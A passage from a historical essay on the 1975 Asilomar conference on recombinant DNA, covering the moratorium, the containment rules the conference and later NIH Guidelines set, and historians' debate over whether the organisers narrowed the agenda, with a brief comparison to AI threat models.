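# The 1975 Asilomar conference, the narrowing of genetic engineering risk, and AI threat models

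## Recombinant DNA and the containment rules of 1975 and 1976

In July 1974, some leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made in the laboratory by joining DNA from different organisms. The technique was new, and nobody could yet tell whether bacteria carrying such DNA might make people ill or disturb the environment. At the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules, held in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, molecular biologists voted to replace the moratorium with safety rules based on containment, meaning measures that keep an organism from escaping. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned that decision into detailed Guidelines.

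Admirers have held up the Asilomar meeting as a model of how scientists can govern a risky technology they created, while historians have criticised it for the subjects its organisers left out. In January 2017, some people who work on artificial intelligence met at the same conference centre to draw up principles for their own field. Judging these claims about the 1975 meeting requires knowing what the biologists feared and what they agreed to do about it.

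### Cutting and joining DNA

Besides its chromosome, a bacterium often carries plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves separately. To make recombinant DNA, a researcher takes a plasmid out of the cell and cuts it open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA only at particular points. Bacteria use these enzymes against invading DNA. The researcher cuts up the DNA of a second organism in the same way. Some restriction enzymes leave "sticky ends", short overhangs that pair with any other end made by the same enzyme, so a fragment of toad DNA will attach to an opened bacterial plasmid. Another enzyme, ligase, seals the joint. The researcher then puts the ring back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign fragment along with the rest of its DNA each time it divides.

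*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) defines the main terms. The plasmid is the vector, a carrier whose own genes maintain the joined molecule inside a cell. A virus can also serve as a vector. The cell that receives the molecule is the host. In a "shotgun" experiment, the researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the pieces at random. At the outset nobody knows which genes have gone where, and much of the later rule-making depended on that uncertainty.

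The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of the human intestinal bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an especially useful restriction enzyme, EcoRI, and Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, discovered that it left sticky ends. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon used it to join two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*.

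### The tumour virus and the gut bacterium

The alarm had started earlier, over an experiment that nobody carried out. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry foreign genes into animal cells. His group planned to link SV40 DNA to a bacterial gene carried on the DNA of lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. Mertz was to find out whether SV40 genes would also multiply inside *E. coli*.

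SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make cultured human cells look like tumour cells. Donald Fredrickson ran NIH from 1975 to 1981 and issued the Guidelines. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reports that Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, and that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into "a bug that grows in your gut".

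The worry was that a laboratory worker might swallow bacteria that had taken up SV40 genes and would copy them at every division. The bacteria might survive in the intestine or pass the genes to the *E. coli* already living there, and no one could then retrieve them. Most biologists thought K-12 was too weak to live outside the laboratory. But Peterson (2010) explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that Berg's group had chosen K-12 because its members exchange genetic material with one another, which most *E. coli* do not. This trait was useful in the laboratory but could be a problem if the strain met related bacteria in someone's intestine.

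Millions of people had received early batches of polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available information suggested no change in their cancer rate. This was reassuring about exposure to the virus through a vaccine, but biologists could learn little from it about a gut bacterium that kept copying the virus's genes.

Laboratory habits increased the danger. Many of the people entering the field had trained as biochemists and had little practice handling germs. Fredrickson describes viruses on open benches and researchers who moved cultures by sucking them up a glass pipette, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. Berg consulted colleagues, and in the autumn of 1971 he postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. He then arranged a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar, held in January 1973, on the dangers of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists reviewed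 the evidence and found no case of a known virus causing human cancer. Recombinant DNA does not appear in the published proceedings.

### Two letters

The hazards came up in earnest five months later, in June 1973, at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England. Boyer described what EcoRI could do, and someone in the audience called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, within about half an hour, those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, the body of eminent scientists that advises the US government.

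*Science* published the Singer–Söll letter on 21 September 1973. Singer and Söll explained that researchers could now join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA and create new plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They said such work might advance knowledge and medicine, but warned that some hybrids might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend action or guidelines.

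The Academy turned to Berg. He and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and the Academy released their letter on 18 July, by which time it had eleven signatories, Boyer and Cohen among them. This is the moratorium letter. Its signers asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading:

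- Type I: making new self-copying plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that their strain did not already have.
- Type II: linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

Berg's shelved experiment would have been type II. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) help explain the less obvious reasoning behind type I. Bacteria carrying a useless foreign gene should grow more slowly than their competitors and die out. A gene for antibiotic resistance, however, can help bacteria survive wherever people use the drug, and such genes were already spreading naturally between bacterial species.

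The moratorium was voluntary and did not cover joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. The signers asked colleagues only to weigh such experiments carefully. They also asked the director of NIH to appoint an advisory committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975.

### Four days in February

NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for the conference, and the Academy sponsored it. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people the session chairs had chosen, people doing or planning recombinant DNA work, and experts who could help assess its hazards. They did not seek official representatives of government agencies. Reporters could attend the conference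 if they agreed not to file stories until it ended.

Three working groups, one on plasmids and bacterial viruses, one on animal viruses, and one on the DNA of higher organisms, were to bring draft recommendations. David Baltimore of MIT opened the Monday session. He said they were there to discuss hazards more than benefits, that the organisers wanted a consensus by Thursday, and that if the people in the room could not reach one, there was nobody else to turn to. Technical talks then took up most of the day. The specialists in plasmids, in lambda, and in animal viruses did not know one another's fields well, and each group had some reason to fear that people outside its field would write the rules for its work.

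On Tuesday Richard Novick presented the plasmid group's report, a long document that divided experiments into many classes and proposed precautions for each. Some participants objected. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked for a show of hands from group members who had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic, and they admitted they had little such experience. James Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter, called for the moratorium to end without the restrictions Novick's group proposed, and Singer asked what had changed in six months.

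Until that afternoon, participants had discussed physical containment, meaning rooms, cabinets and procedures. In a session he led, Sydney Brenner of Cambridge pressed for biological containment as well, which meant using bacteria and vectors too disabled to survive outside the laboratory. The idea, the most useful of the week, was not wholly new, but it offered researchers a way back to work. The lambda specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer vector on paper.

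The animal-virus group thought most of its experiments could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, dissented and wanted nobody to start until safer vectors existed. A day later the group changed its position and asked for both kinds of containment.

Donald Brown reported on Wednesday for the third group, which had listed three ways animal or plant DNA in a bacterium might do harm. The gene might work in the bacterium and produce a poison. It might make the bacterium more virulent or let it live in new places. The DNA might also pass into plant or animal cells and alter them. The group had few facts with which to rank these possibilities, and the experiments that could have supplied them were often suspected of being dangerous themselves. The group assigned all shotgun experiments to the highest class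 of hazard. This dismayed people who would now need high-containment rooms, which were scarce.

After dinner, the lawyer Alexander Capron told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin, also a lawyer, explained negligence and strict liability, and mentioned in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this did more than any technical paper to strengthen the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a provisional statement.

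Berg had until noon on Thursday to get the statement approved. He preferred to avoid formal ballots, but Brenner proposed a show of hands on whether the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority voted in favour. The details were harder to agree on. Speakers argued over which experiment belonged at which level, and one protested that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's text. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the statement as a whole. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

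The show of hands was nearly unanimous, as Berg and colleagues report, but it did not measure how far people agreed on particulars. Anderson, one of the fiercest critics, told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The participants also left the final wording to the organisers, who redrafted it over the following weeks. The organisers cut one section of the provisional statement, partly because the meeting had never discussed it, and added an outline of possible ways to monitor compliance.

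### The Summary Statement

The organisers' final text, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* in June 1975. Its two principles are that scientists should make containment an essential part of experimental design, and that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge grew.

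The organisers named four levels of risk. Minimal risk called for the ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing coats and not eating. For low risk, they added a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray. Moderate risk called for gloves, laboratory air pressure below that of the surroundings, and hosts and vectors that grow poorly outside the laboratory. At high risk, workers would pass through air locks, change their clothes and shower on the way out, and use only rigorously tested hosts and vectors. The organisers wanted to defer a few experiments altogether: those using DNA from highly dangerous disease agents, those using genes for toxins, and those using more than ten litres of culture where the product might be harmful.

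The conference's proposals were not binding. The organisers urged individual scientists to use them as a guide until national bodies had written codes of practice. In the United States, NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### P levels and EK levels

The committee then spent a year writing three drafts of more precise guidelines. In February 1976, Fredrickson presented the result at a public meeting to a second panel, which included consultants in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. He issued the Guidelines on 23 June, and NIH (1976) said they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations when it announced them.

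NIH kept the principle of matching containment to risk but now graded physical and biological containment separately. Singer's summary lists four physical levels. P1 is standard microbiological practice. P2 and P3 add progressively more special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and low-pressure rooms. P4 is an isolated facility built for maximum containment.

The biological levels applied to systems built on *E. coli* K-12. EK1 systems used ordinary K-12 with existing vectors that spread poorly by themselves. EK2 systems used a host or vector with genetic changes that disabled it further, for example by making it need unusual nutrients or die when exposed to bile salts, and laboratory tests had to confirm that it hardly survived outside the lab. EK3 systems were EK2 systems that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. Each permitted experiment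 had both a physical and a biological level, on the argument that either barrier could still contain the organism if the other failed.

NIH estimated the risk mainly from the source of the foreign DNA. For shotgun experiments in *E. coli*, Singer gives these requirements, among others:

| Source of the foreign DNA | Physical and biological level |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
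| Plants and lower organisms such as fungi, if harmless | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

A biologist who wanted to clone genes from a harmless soil or gut bacterium that already swaps DNA with *E. coli* in nature would first check the list of forbidden experiments, which in the Guidelines had grown to include any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment. Her experiment is not on the list. The source causes no disease, and because the two species already trade genes, she is unlikely to create a combination that has not already arisen in nature. She therefore needs P1 containment, which is a well-run ordinary laboratory, and EK1, which is the usual strain of *E. coli*.

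Now suppose that her colleague down the corridor wants to do the same with DNA from the tissue of an adult monkey. This too is permitted, but it sits at the top of the scale for two reasons. Genes from a primate are the likeliest to have an effect in a human body, and the tissue may harbour viruses that nobody has noticed. He may choose P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. In practice he has no choice, because by January 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems and no one had submitted an EK3 system at all. He must find one of the few P4 facilities. The organisers of Asilomar would have let him work in a moderate-risk laboratory with a disabled host. (DNA from animal viruses carried the same requirement as primate DNA, so Berg's plan of 1971 would apparently have needed P4 as well.)

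The researcher working with monkey DNA could lower the containment requirement by learning more about the DNA. DNA from embryonic tissue, which is less likely to contain stray viruses, needed only P3 and EK2. Once he had isolated a single clone, characterised it rigorously and shown it to be free of harmful genes, he could ask to continue at P2 and EK1. The levels thus reflected uncertainty as much as danger. In its draft environmental statement of 1976, NIH acknowledged that no one knew of a hazardous agent made by recombinant DNA, and that confidence in the Guidelines rested essentially on "the judgment of scientists". NIH later relaxed the Guidelines as evidence came in.

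### The force of a funding condition

Congress had passed no law on recombinant DNA, and NIH had no general power to police laboratories, but it could attach conditions to the research it funded. Under the Guidelines, an applicant had to estimate the hazard of the proposed work and state the planned containment. The applicant's institution had to set up a biohazards committee that could inspect and certify the facilities. The scientists who reviewed the application for NIH then assessed the hazard and containment levels themselves, and the procedures NIH proposed in 1976 encouraged them to reject projects with irresponsibly weak containment.

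This worked because academic biologists had few other sources of funding. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, points out in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that most money for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federal, mainly from NIH and the National Science Foundation, so a researcher who broke the rules risked a career's funding. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation in 1980, NIH penalised him on his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

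The original NIH Guidelines were binding only on research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977 four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had said that they would apply the Guidelines to their own grantees. In 1976 a company that paid for its own experiments could legally ignore every P and EK containment level, though Singer expected extensive voluntary compliance in the private sector and officials were looking for ways to extend the requirements to it. Laboratories abroad answered to their own governments, and Britain wrote separate guidelines that prohibited no experiment outright.

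The biologists had worked from what people in AI now call a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and with what capability. In theirs, a careless laboratory worker might swallow a bacterium able to survive in the gut and spread its new genes. Many AI threat models centre on model-level hazards, which are dangers that people attribute to what a model can do or tends to do. People can therefore test for these hazards on the model itself, for instance by checking whether it will guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such tests reveal little about who controls the model or what governments and companies intend to do with it. The biologists' critics say Asilomar narrowed the argument about genetic engineering. Are AI developers narrowing the argument about their technology in the same way when they concentrate on hazards they can measure in a model?

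## The historians' case that the agenda was narrowed

Critics who accuse the organisers of Asilomar of narrowing the debate over genetic engineering need to show that it had been wider before, and they can. For more than ten years before the conference, scientists, theologians and politicians had argued about what biologists might one day do to human beings, and little of that argument concerned bacteria escaping from a laboratory.

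People can narrow a dispute by dropping topics, limiting who decides, considering only one kind of remedy, or putting one institution in charge. Critics of Asilomar tend not to distinguish among these, although the evidence for each is different and some of it is much better than the rest.

### The quarrel over a "new biology"

In November 1962 the Ciba Foundation brought 27 scientists, six of them Nobel laureates, to London for a symposium called *Man and His Future*. The American geneticist Hermann Muller argued for "germinal choice", meaning artificial insemination with sperm from men he thought superior. Joshua Lederberg, who would later vote against the Asilomar statement, thought selective breeding too slow and wanted to intervene in human development directly. Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, proposed a tax on children to get "more socially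 desirable" people to have more of them. He later said he had been speaking playfully. Marc Klein, a French endocrinologist whom the Nazis had deported to Auschwitz, objected that such policies would deepen inequality, but nobody answered him, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, follows the dispute from there. Muller and Lederberg both wrote about cloning people long before anyone could clone a mouse, and Lederberg did so in his weekly *Washington Post* column. Leon Kass, a molecular biologist who became an ethicist, replied to one column that programmed reproduction would dehumanise people. In *Science* in 1971, he called for political control of the research and said the remaining questions were "what kind of control, when, by whom, and for what purpose". In West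 Germany, the sociologist Friedrich Wagner and the contributors to his 1969 book on human breeding compared the American proposals directly with Nazi eugenics.

Politicians had taken an interest too. In February 1968 Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on the ethical, legal and political questions that the new biology raised. Lederberg and his Stanford colleague Arthur Kornberg, both Nobel laureates, testified against it. In 1970 an NIH advisory council held a meeting on deliberate genetic change, where the geneticist Arno Motulsky asked whether scientists should declare a moratorium on research that might lead to human cloning, though he thought it would be very difficult. The next year Watson told a House committee that human cloning was "far too important to be left solely in the hands of" scientists and doctors.

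Berg encountered this argument in person in the summer of 1971, when he described his planned tumour-virus experiment at a summer school in Sicily and the students held an evening debate on genetic engineering. The journalist John Lear, whose account Cobb quotes, wrote that about eighty people argued until midnight about ethics and human engineering, while Berg, who would rather have discussed health hazards, got no chance to speak. Cobb identifies two errors in what Lear wrote about Crick, who sat through the debate in silence, so Lear's account of the scene may be exaggerated.

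Brandt claims that Asilomar narrowed the debate. In the 1960s people had argued about whether anyone should redesign human beings. By the mid-1970s they were arguing about the risks of particular experiments and who should regulate them. Her best evidence is a letter that Kenneth Quade, of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg in February 1975. Quade asked whether laboratories would be producing human life by 1980, and whether some countries would be making more people in laboratories than in wombs by the end of the century. He wanted the conference to confirm or deny it. Berg wrote back by hand, "Sorry, but these matters are not the subject of the conference later this month."

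That reply proves that Berg kept the subject out. Whether this narrowed the agenda depends on whether the subject was separate from recombinant DNA. Brandt points out that the people doing recombinant DNA work were mostly younger than the eugenicists and had quite different aims. One could argue that they had called a meeting about a new laboratory method and had no obligation to discuss cloning. But *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of oral histories of the controversy, lists whether recombinant DNA techniques would sooner or later lead to genetic engineering of humans among the questions nobody could answer in the early 1970s. Scientists had also predicted human genetic engineering throughout the 1960s. Brandt observes that when members of the public repeated these predictions ten years later, molecular biologists told them to stop confusing science with science fiction.

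Two further facts limit her claim. First, the fear of laboratory accidents was already part of the older debate. In 1971 the Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet had called for a worldwide halt to research on the genetics of dangerous microbes, because he expected an accident to kill enormous numbers of people. The organisers of Asilomar thus took up one part of an existing debate and left out the rest. Second, the public continued to raise the other issues. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, protesters took over the stage chanting "We shall not be cloned". In West Germany the arguments over recombinant DNA, cloning and embryo research remained linked into the 1980s, especially after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978. The debate therefore narrowed around 1975 only among scientists and officials, mainly in the United States.

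### What Baltimore ruled out

The best evidence that the organisers deliberately dropped a topic concerns weapons. David Baltimore, opening the conference for the organising committee, told participants that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". He called the issue very serious and said that many of those present had long cared about it, but added that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". Cobb takes these words from Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), the most detailed critical history of the period, which draws on archives, government records, interviews and tape recordings of the conference.

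The record on human genetic engineering is a little less direct. The evidence includes Berg's note to Quade and the account of Charles Weiner, a historian of science who was interviewing scientists about the controversy by September 1975. In a passage quoted in *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025), Weiner wrote that the organisers excluded possible abuses of the research and wider ethical issues, including human genetic intervention. Stevens and Newman campaign against much of modern biotechnology and have an interest in showing that the agenda was narrowed, but the quoted words are Weiner's and are consistent with Berg's note.

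Why weapons were off the agenda is less clear. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) gives the common explanation, which is that the organisers feared an alarmist reaction and used the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a pretext, since it supposedly covered the matter already. Cobb's archival work makes the claim about the convention hard to believe. Shortly after the conference, Baltimore told his fellow organisers that he had publicly suggested an international treaty, and that an official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had then phoned to tell him that the 1972 convention covered the development of new biological weapons. Since Baltimore needed to be told this, he had probably not been relying on the convention a few weeks earlier.

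Richard Novick's plasmid group raised the subject of biological weapons with the organisers in a report it finished on the eve of the conference. Novick had campaigned against such weapons, and the report ended with a statement that "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" from altered microorganisms lay in military uses. The group wanted the conference's final declaration to call for an international treaty banning the construction of such organisms for any military purpose.

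The word "biohazards" matters here. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes the working groups' task as identifying potential biohazards and gathering evidence about them. Novick's group did not try to smuggle politics into a technical report. Its members had looked for hazards, as Berg had asked them to, and they judged that the largest one came from armies. (The Soviet Union had by then begun a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA, which nobody at Asilomar seems to have known.)

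### Who came and who did not

Attendance was by invitation. In the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, Briggle counts 153 participants, slightly fewer than the organisers did. He says that all were scientists, mostly American molecular biologists, except for 16 journalists and four lawyers, and that nobody represented ethics, social science, ecology, epidemiology or any public-interest organisation.

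That is broadly right but a bit too sweeping. Ephraim Anderson, who questioned the plasmid group most fiercely, was an authority on intestinal infections. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, had contributed to a 1972 volume on the ethics of the new genetics alongside Kass and several philosophers and theologians. So the organisers did invite someone from the older debate, but they asked him to talk about the law.

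Cobb says that historians have not studied how the other participants were chosen, and that the selection seems to have been largely Berg's personal choice. He singles out Matthew Meselson of Harvard, who had isolated the first restriction enzyme, knew a great deal about biological weapons, and had helped persuade President Nixon to give up the American programme in 1969. Cobb found no mention of Asilomar in Meselson's papers and no sign in Berg's that anyone had considered inviting him. The lack of letters is weak evidence that anyone decided to keep Meselson away, but it is better evidence that Berg did not think of weapons when he considered whom he needed.

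Berg does not seem to have wanted only technicians involved. When the immunologist Niels Jerne hesitated to join the organising committee because he did not know the field, Berg told him in a letter that first-hand knowledge of the technology was not required, and that he was looking for wisdom and good judgement. But Jerne was a senior scientist who ran a research institute, and John Tooze of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) later recalled him as thinking "the whole damn thing was wrong" because nobody should regulate curiosity. This evidence suggests that Berg was willing to recruit from outside his specialty, but not from outside science.

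The most obvious absentees were the critics on the left. Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists founded in 1969, sent the conference an open letter. Peterson distinguishes such radicals from the more numerous reformers among American scientists. Both groups wanted open public discussion of genetic engineering. The reformers thought that scientists should lead in proposing policy, because they had the expertise to weigh risks against benefits. The radicals wanted the public to have much more say, over the choice of research as well as its safety. Asilomar's organisers acted on the reformers' view, so the letter came from people who disputed the basis of the meeting.

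Most people "just read and threw away" the document, according to Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, and it seems to have had no effect. It bothered Brenner that Science for the People was not there, but nobody from the group wanted to be the token radical. Jonathan King, a member, said that having one person from the left among 150 would have been a set-up. Cobb calls the reasons for the group's absence complex, and the organisers were not solely to blame. More invitations might not have helped, since Brenner noticed that the real discussion took place among fairly old people while the graduate students in the room kept quiet.

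### From a treaty to a containment level

By 1975 people had proposed many responses to genetic engineering. Mondale had wanted a commission, Kass political control, Burnet a worldwide halt and Novick's group a treaty. Containment was another option, but unlike the others it assumed that the work would go ahead.

Containment is meant to prevent accidents. If researchers working for an army make a bacterium more infectious, they can follow every containment rule and still produce a weapon, because somebody intends to release the organism on purpose. A rule about the purpose of experiments might prevent this, which is presumably why the plasmid group asked for a treaty rather than stricter containment.

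Wright's tapes record how that request was handled on the last morning. She reports that several participants tried repeatedly to add a sentence saying that some experiments were too dangerous for anyone to perform under any circumstances, and that Berg and Baltimore firmly opposed them. When someone asked why the organisers had left the plasmid group's statement on weapons out of the draft, Baltimore answered that it was "a conscious decision". He said the participants had split over whether this was a practical or a philosophical question, and that a number of them had told the organisers at length that it concerned the right of free inquiry.

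Berg then offered a substitute, that "there is a class of experiments that should not be done at all", regardless of the type of containment available today. The participants adopted it with few dissenters. The plasmid group had wanted a treaty permanently prohibiting genetic engineering for military purposes. Berg's version mentions neither armies nor a treaty, and the word "today" leaves open the possibility of allowing the experiments if containment improves. This seems to be the clearest single instance of narrowing at Asilomar, because the record preserves both proposals and the reason Baltimore gave for dropping the first.

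The previous evening, the lawyers had presented the scientists with a different kind of remedy, legal liability, which applies after harm has occurred. Under negligence law, an injured person has to show that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, whoever ran the activity has to pay even if they took every precaution, so a careful laboratory could still have owed compensation to a cleaner who fell ill because of its work. The organisers did not include compensation in their proposals. Fredrickson wrote, in an account published 16 years later, that the session mainly strengthened the scientists' resolve to write the rules themselves, but this is one man's impression of the mood.

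### Keeping the matter at NIH

Berg and his co-signers turned to NIH in the moratorium letter, so the choice of institution came before the conference. Wright emphasizes this sequence. In an email that the virologist Wain-Hobson prints in *Spineless. Again*, she calls the conference "an inherently political event" that was meant to support an earlier decision to have NIH develop voluntary controls. Her account of the sequence is hard to dispute because it rests on a published letter, but her claim about its purpose is an interpretation.

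The organisers' own remarks give her case some support. Stevens and Newman quote Baltimore telling an audience at MIT in 1974 that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to restrict researchers too tightly. In the same talk he acknowledged that scientists were stuck between their own interest and the public's. Berg was blunter, warning in a remark that Briggle quotes from a 2001 essay by Wright that others might impose standards on the scientists if the recommendations looked self-serving. "We must start high and work down," he said. To come away from four days at Asilomar without a single suggestion, he said, would be "telling the government to do it for us".

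Wright and Briggle both take this as evidence of a strategy to be strict at first, win trust and relax later. But the organisers gave the same advice, in more respectable language, in their published Summary Statement, and a cautious person facing an unknown hazard would also start with strict rules and loosen them. Berg may well have had both motives. Caution does not explain the part of the remark about the government, however. Berg later wrote, in a line that *Trust in Science* quotes, that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

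Turning to NIH, a government agency, was consistent with the scientists' hope of keeping the government out, because NIH ran on the advice of scientists. A statute, or an order from the secretary of labor, would have given the decisions to people who did not depend on biologists to understand the issue and who could regulate companies as well as universities. European biologists followed a similar course. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) traces how EMBO, a body of molecular biologists, became a scientific adviser on recombinant DNA guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

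Soon after the conference, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy, and making it in private. "In private" was not quite fair, since reporters were in the room, but the charge that they were making public policy is better supported. Nobody outside the profession had a vote, and NIH immediately adopted the result as its interim rules. By the time Fredrickson consulted his broader panel in 1976, the drafters had spent a year on containment levels, and the subject of the document under review was already fixed.

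### Interests, habits and beliefs

The historians agree on a good deal of this record. They part company over what explains it.

In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), Wright argues that the dispute was never settled by solving its technical problems. Governments, corporations, scientists and sections of the public pressed their interests, and the outcome reflected their relative strength. She takes part of her method from political scientists who had attacked the idea that policy emerges from open competition between groups. They held that much political power is used to keep subjects from ever coming to a vote. The rest comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that the accepted way of talking about a subject helps to determine who has authority over it. Applying this to Asilomar, Briggle argues that once the organisers had defined genetic engineering as a technical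 problem, only scientists could solve it, and it followed that scientists should be in charge.

This accounts well for the dislike of outside control that Berg and Baltimore expressed. It explains the role of commerce in early 1975 less well. Wright's own book dates genetic engineering's entry into business to between 1976 and 1979, and the "cloning gold rush" to after that. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method before the conference, but there was hardly an industry yet to press its interests there. The scientists' own interest in governing themselves fits the date better.

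Sheldon Krimsky's social history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) focuses more on how the controversy developed among the people involved than on any single motive. Such an account can explain the narrowing without assuming that anyone planned it. The matter passed from the Gordon Conference to Berg's committee and then to three working groups of specialists. Each step was reasonable, but each slightly reduced the number of people involved and the range of questions they considered. Krimsky's sources include interviews that Weiner recorded soon after the events.

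Weiner himself complained that the scientists at Asilomar concentrated "on the means, not the ends". The Guidelines that followed fit that description, since the choice between P3 and P4 containment did not depend on whether the knowledge was worth having or what somebody might eventually do with it. This is a criticism only if one thinks a safety code ought to deal with ends, and most safety codes do not. Weiner's stronger point is historical. Biologists had been discussing ends in public since the war, but when they acquired the means, they held a meeting on a different subject.

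Benjamin Hurlbut traces the narrowing to a belief that science first produces something new and law then follows. Anyone who believes this will naturally let scientists say what the new thing is and which of its dangers are real, and will expect legislators to wait for the answer. Even a perfectly selfless biologist who held this belief would have drawn up much the same agenda. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut locates the legacy of Asilomar in this approach to self-regulation rather than in any particular containment rule. He thinks it secured the scientists' autonomy for a while but bred distrust in the long run. That last claim is about cause and effect over fifty years, so it is much harder to establish than what Baltimore said at the conference.

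Shobita Parthasarathy, who works on public policy and technology, sees Asilomar as a missed chance for public governance. No tape or letter from 1975 can settle whether she is right, because that depends on what a broader group of people would have asked and whether anyone would have acted on it.

The explanations also differ on what the organisers would have done if no outside regulation had threatened. Wright's implies that they would have been willing to discuss weapons and human genetics. Hurlbut's implies that they would have left those subjects to others anyway, because to them the science came first. The surviving quotations do not settle which explanation is right. They show that Berg and Baltimore wanted scientists to keep control of the rules and that both men kept certain subjects off the agenda, but not that they excluded those subjects in order to keep control. The reason Baltimore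 gave on the last morning for leaving out weapons was that the participants disagreed about free inquiry. Berg gave no reason in his reply to Quade about human cloning.

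## The organisers' case for a limited agenda

Berg gave Quade no reason for leaving out human cloning, but over the next forty years he and his fellow organisers gave several for limiting the agenda. They said that a short meeting had to concentrate on one decision, that biologists were not qualified to rule on ethics or arms, and that other people could take up the remaining questions when the time came. They also wanted rules that laboratories would obey. Their defenders often add that a treaty already covered biological weapons, though it is hard to find an organiser saying so before the conference.

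The organisers made most of this defence after the conference. Katja Grace (2015) collected much of it in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and interviewed Berg and Baltimore. She also quotes their critics at length, above all Sheldon Krimsky, so her study is a convenient place to compare the two sides.

### One decision in four days

*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) confirms that the organisers deliberately left out the wider uses of genetic engineering. It explains that there was too little time and that it was too early to consider such speculative and remote applications. The urgent question was whether experiments that people were already planning might make someone ill.

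The organisers had reason to hurry. Once Cohen and Boyer had made the technique easy, scientists kept telephoning Berg to ask for materials. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, reports that he would ask callers about the dangers of what they were planning and find that they had not thought about them at all. From July 1974 the moratorium restrained the riskiest of this work, but it depended entirely on goodwill.

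Even the one question they did take up needed more time than they had. Novick's plasmid group had considered how unlikely it was that the K-12 strain would turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb such calculations, and that biologists did not dismiss this hazard until a 1977 conference at Falmouth, where they relied on similar reasoning. If 150 specialists could not take in their own technical reports in three and a half days, they would hardly have settled the future of human heredity as well.

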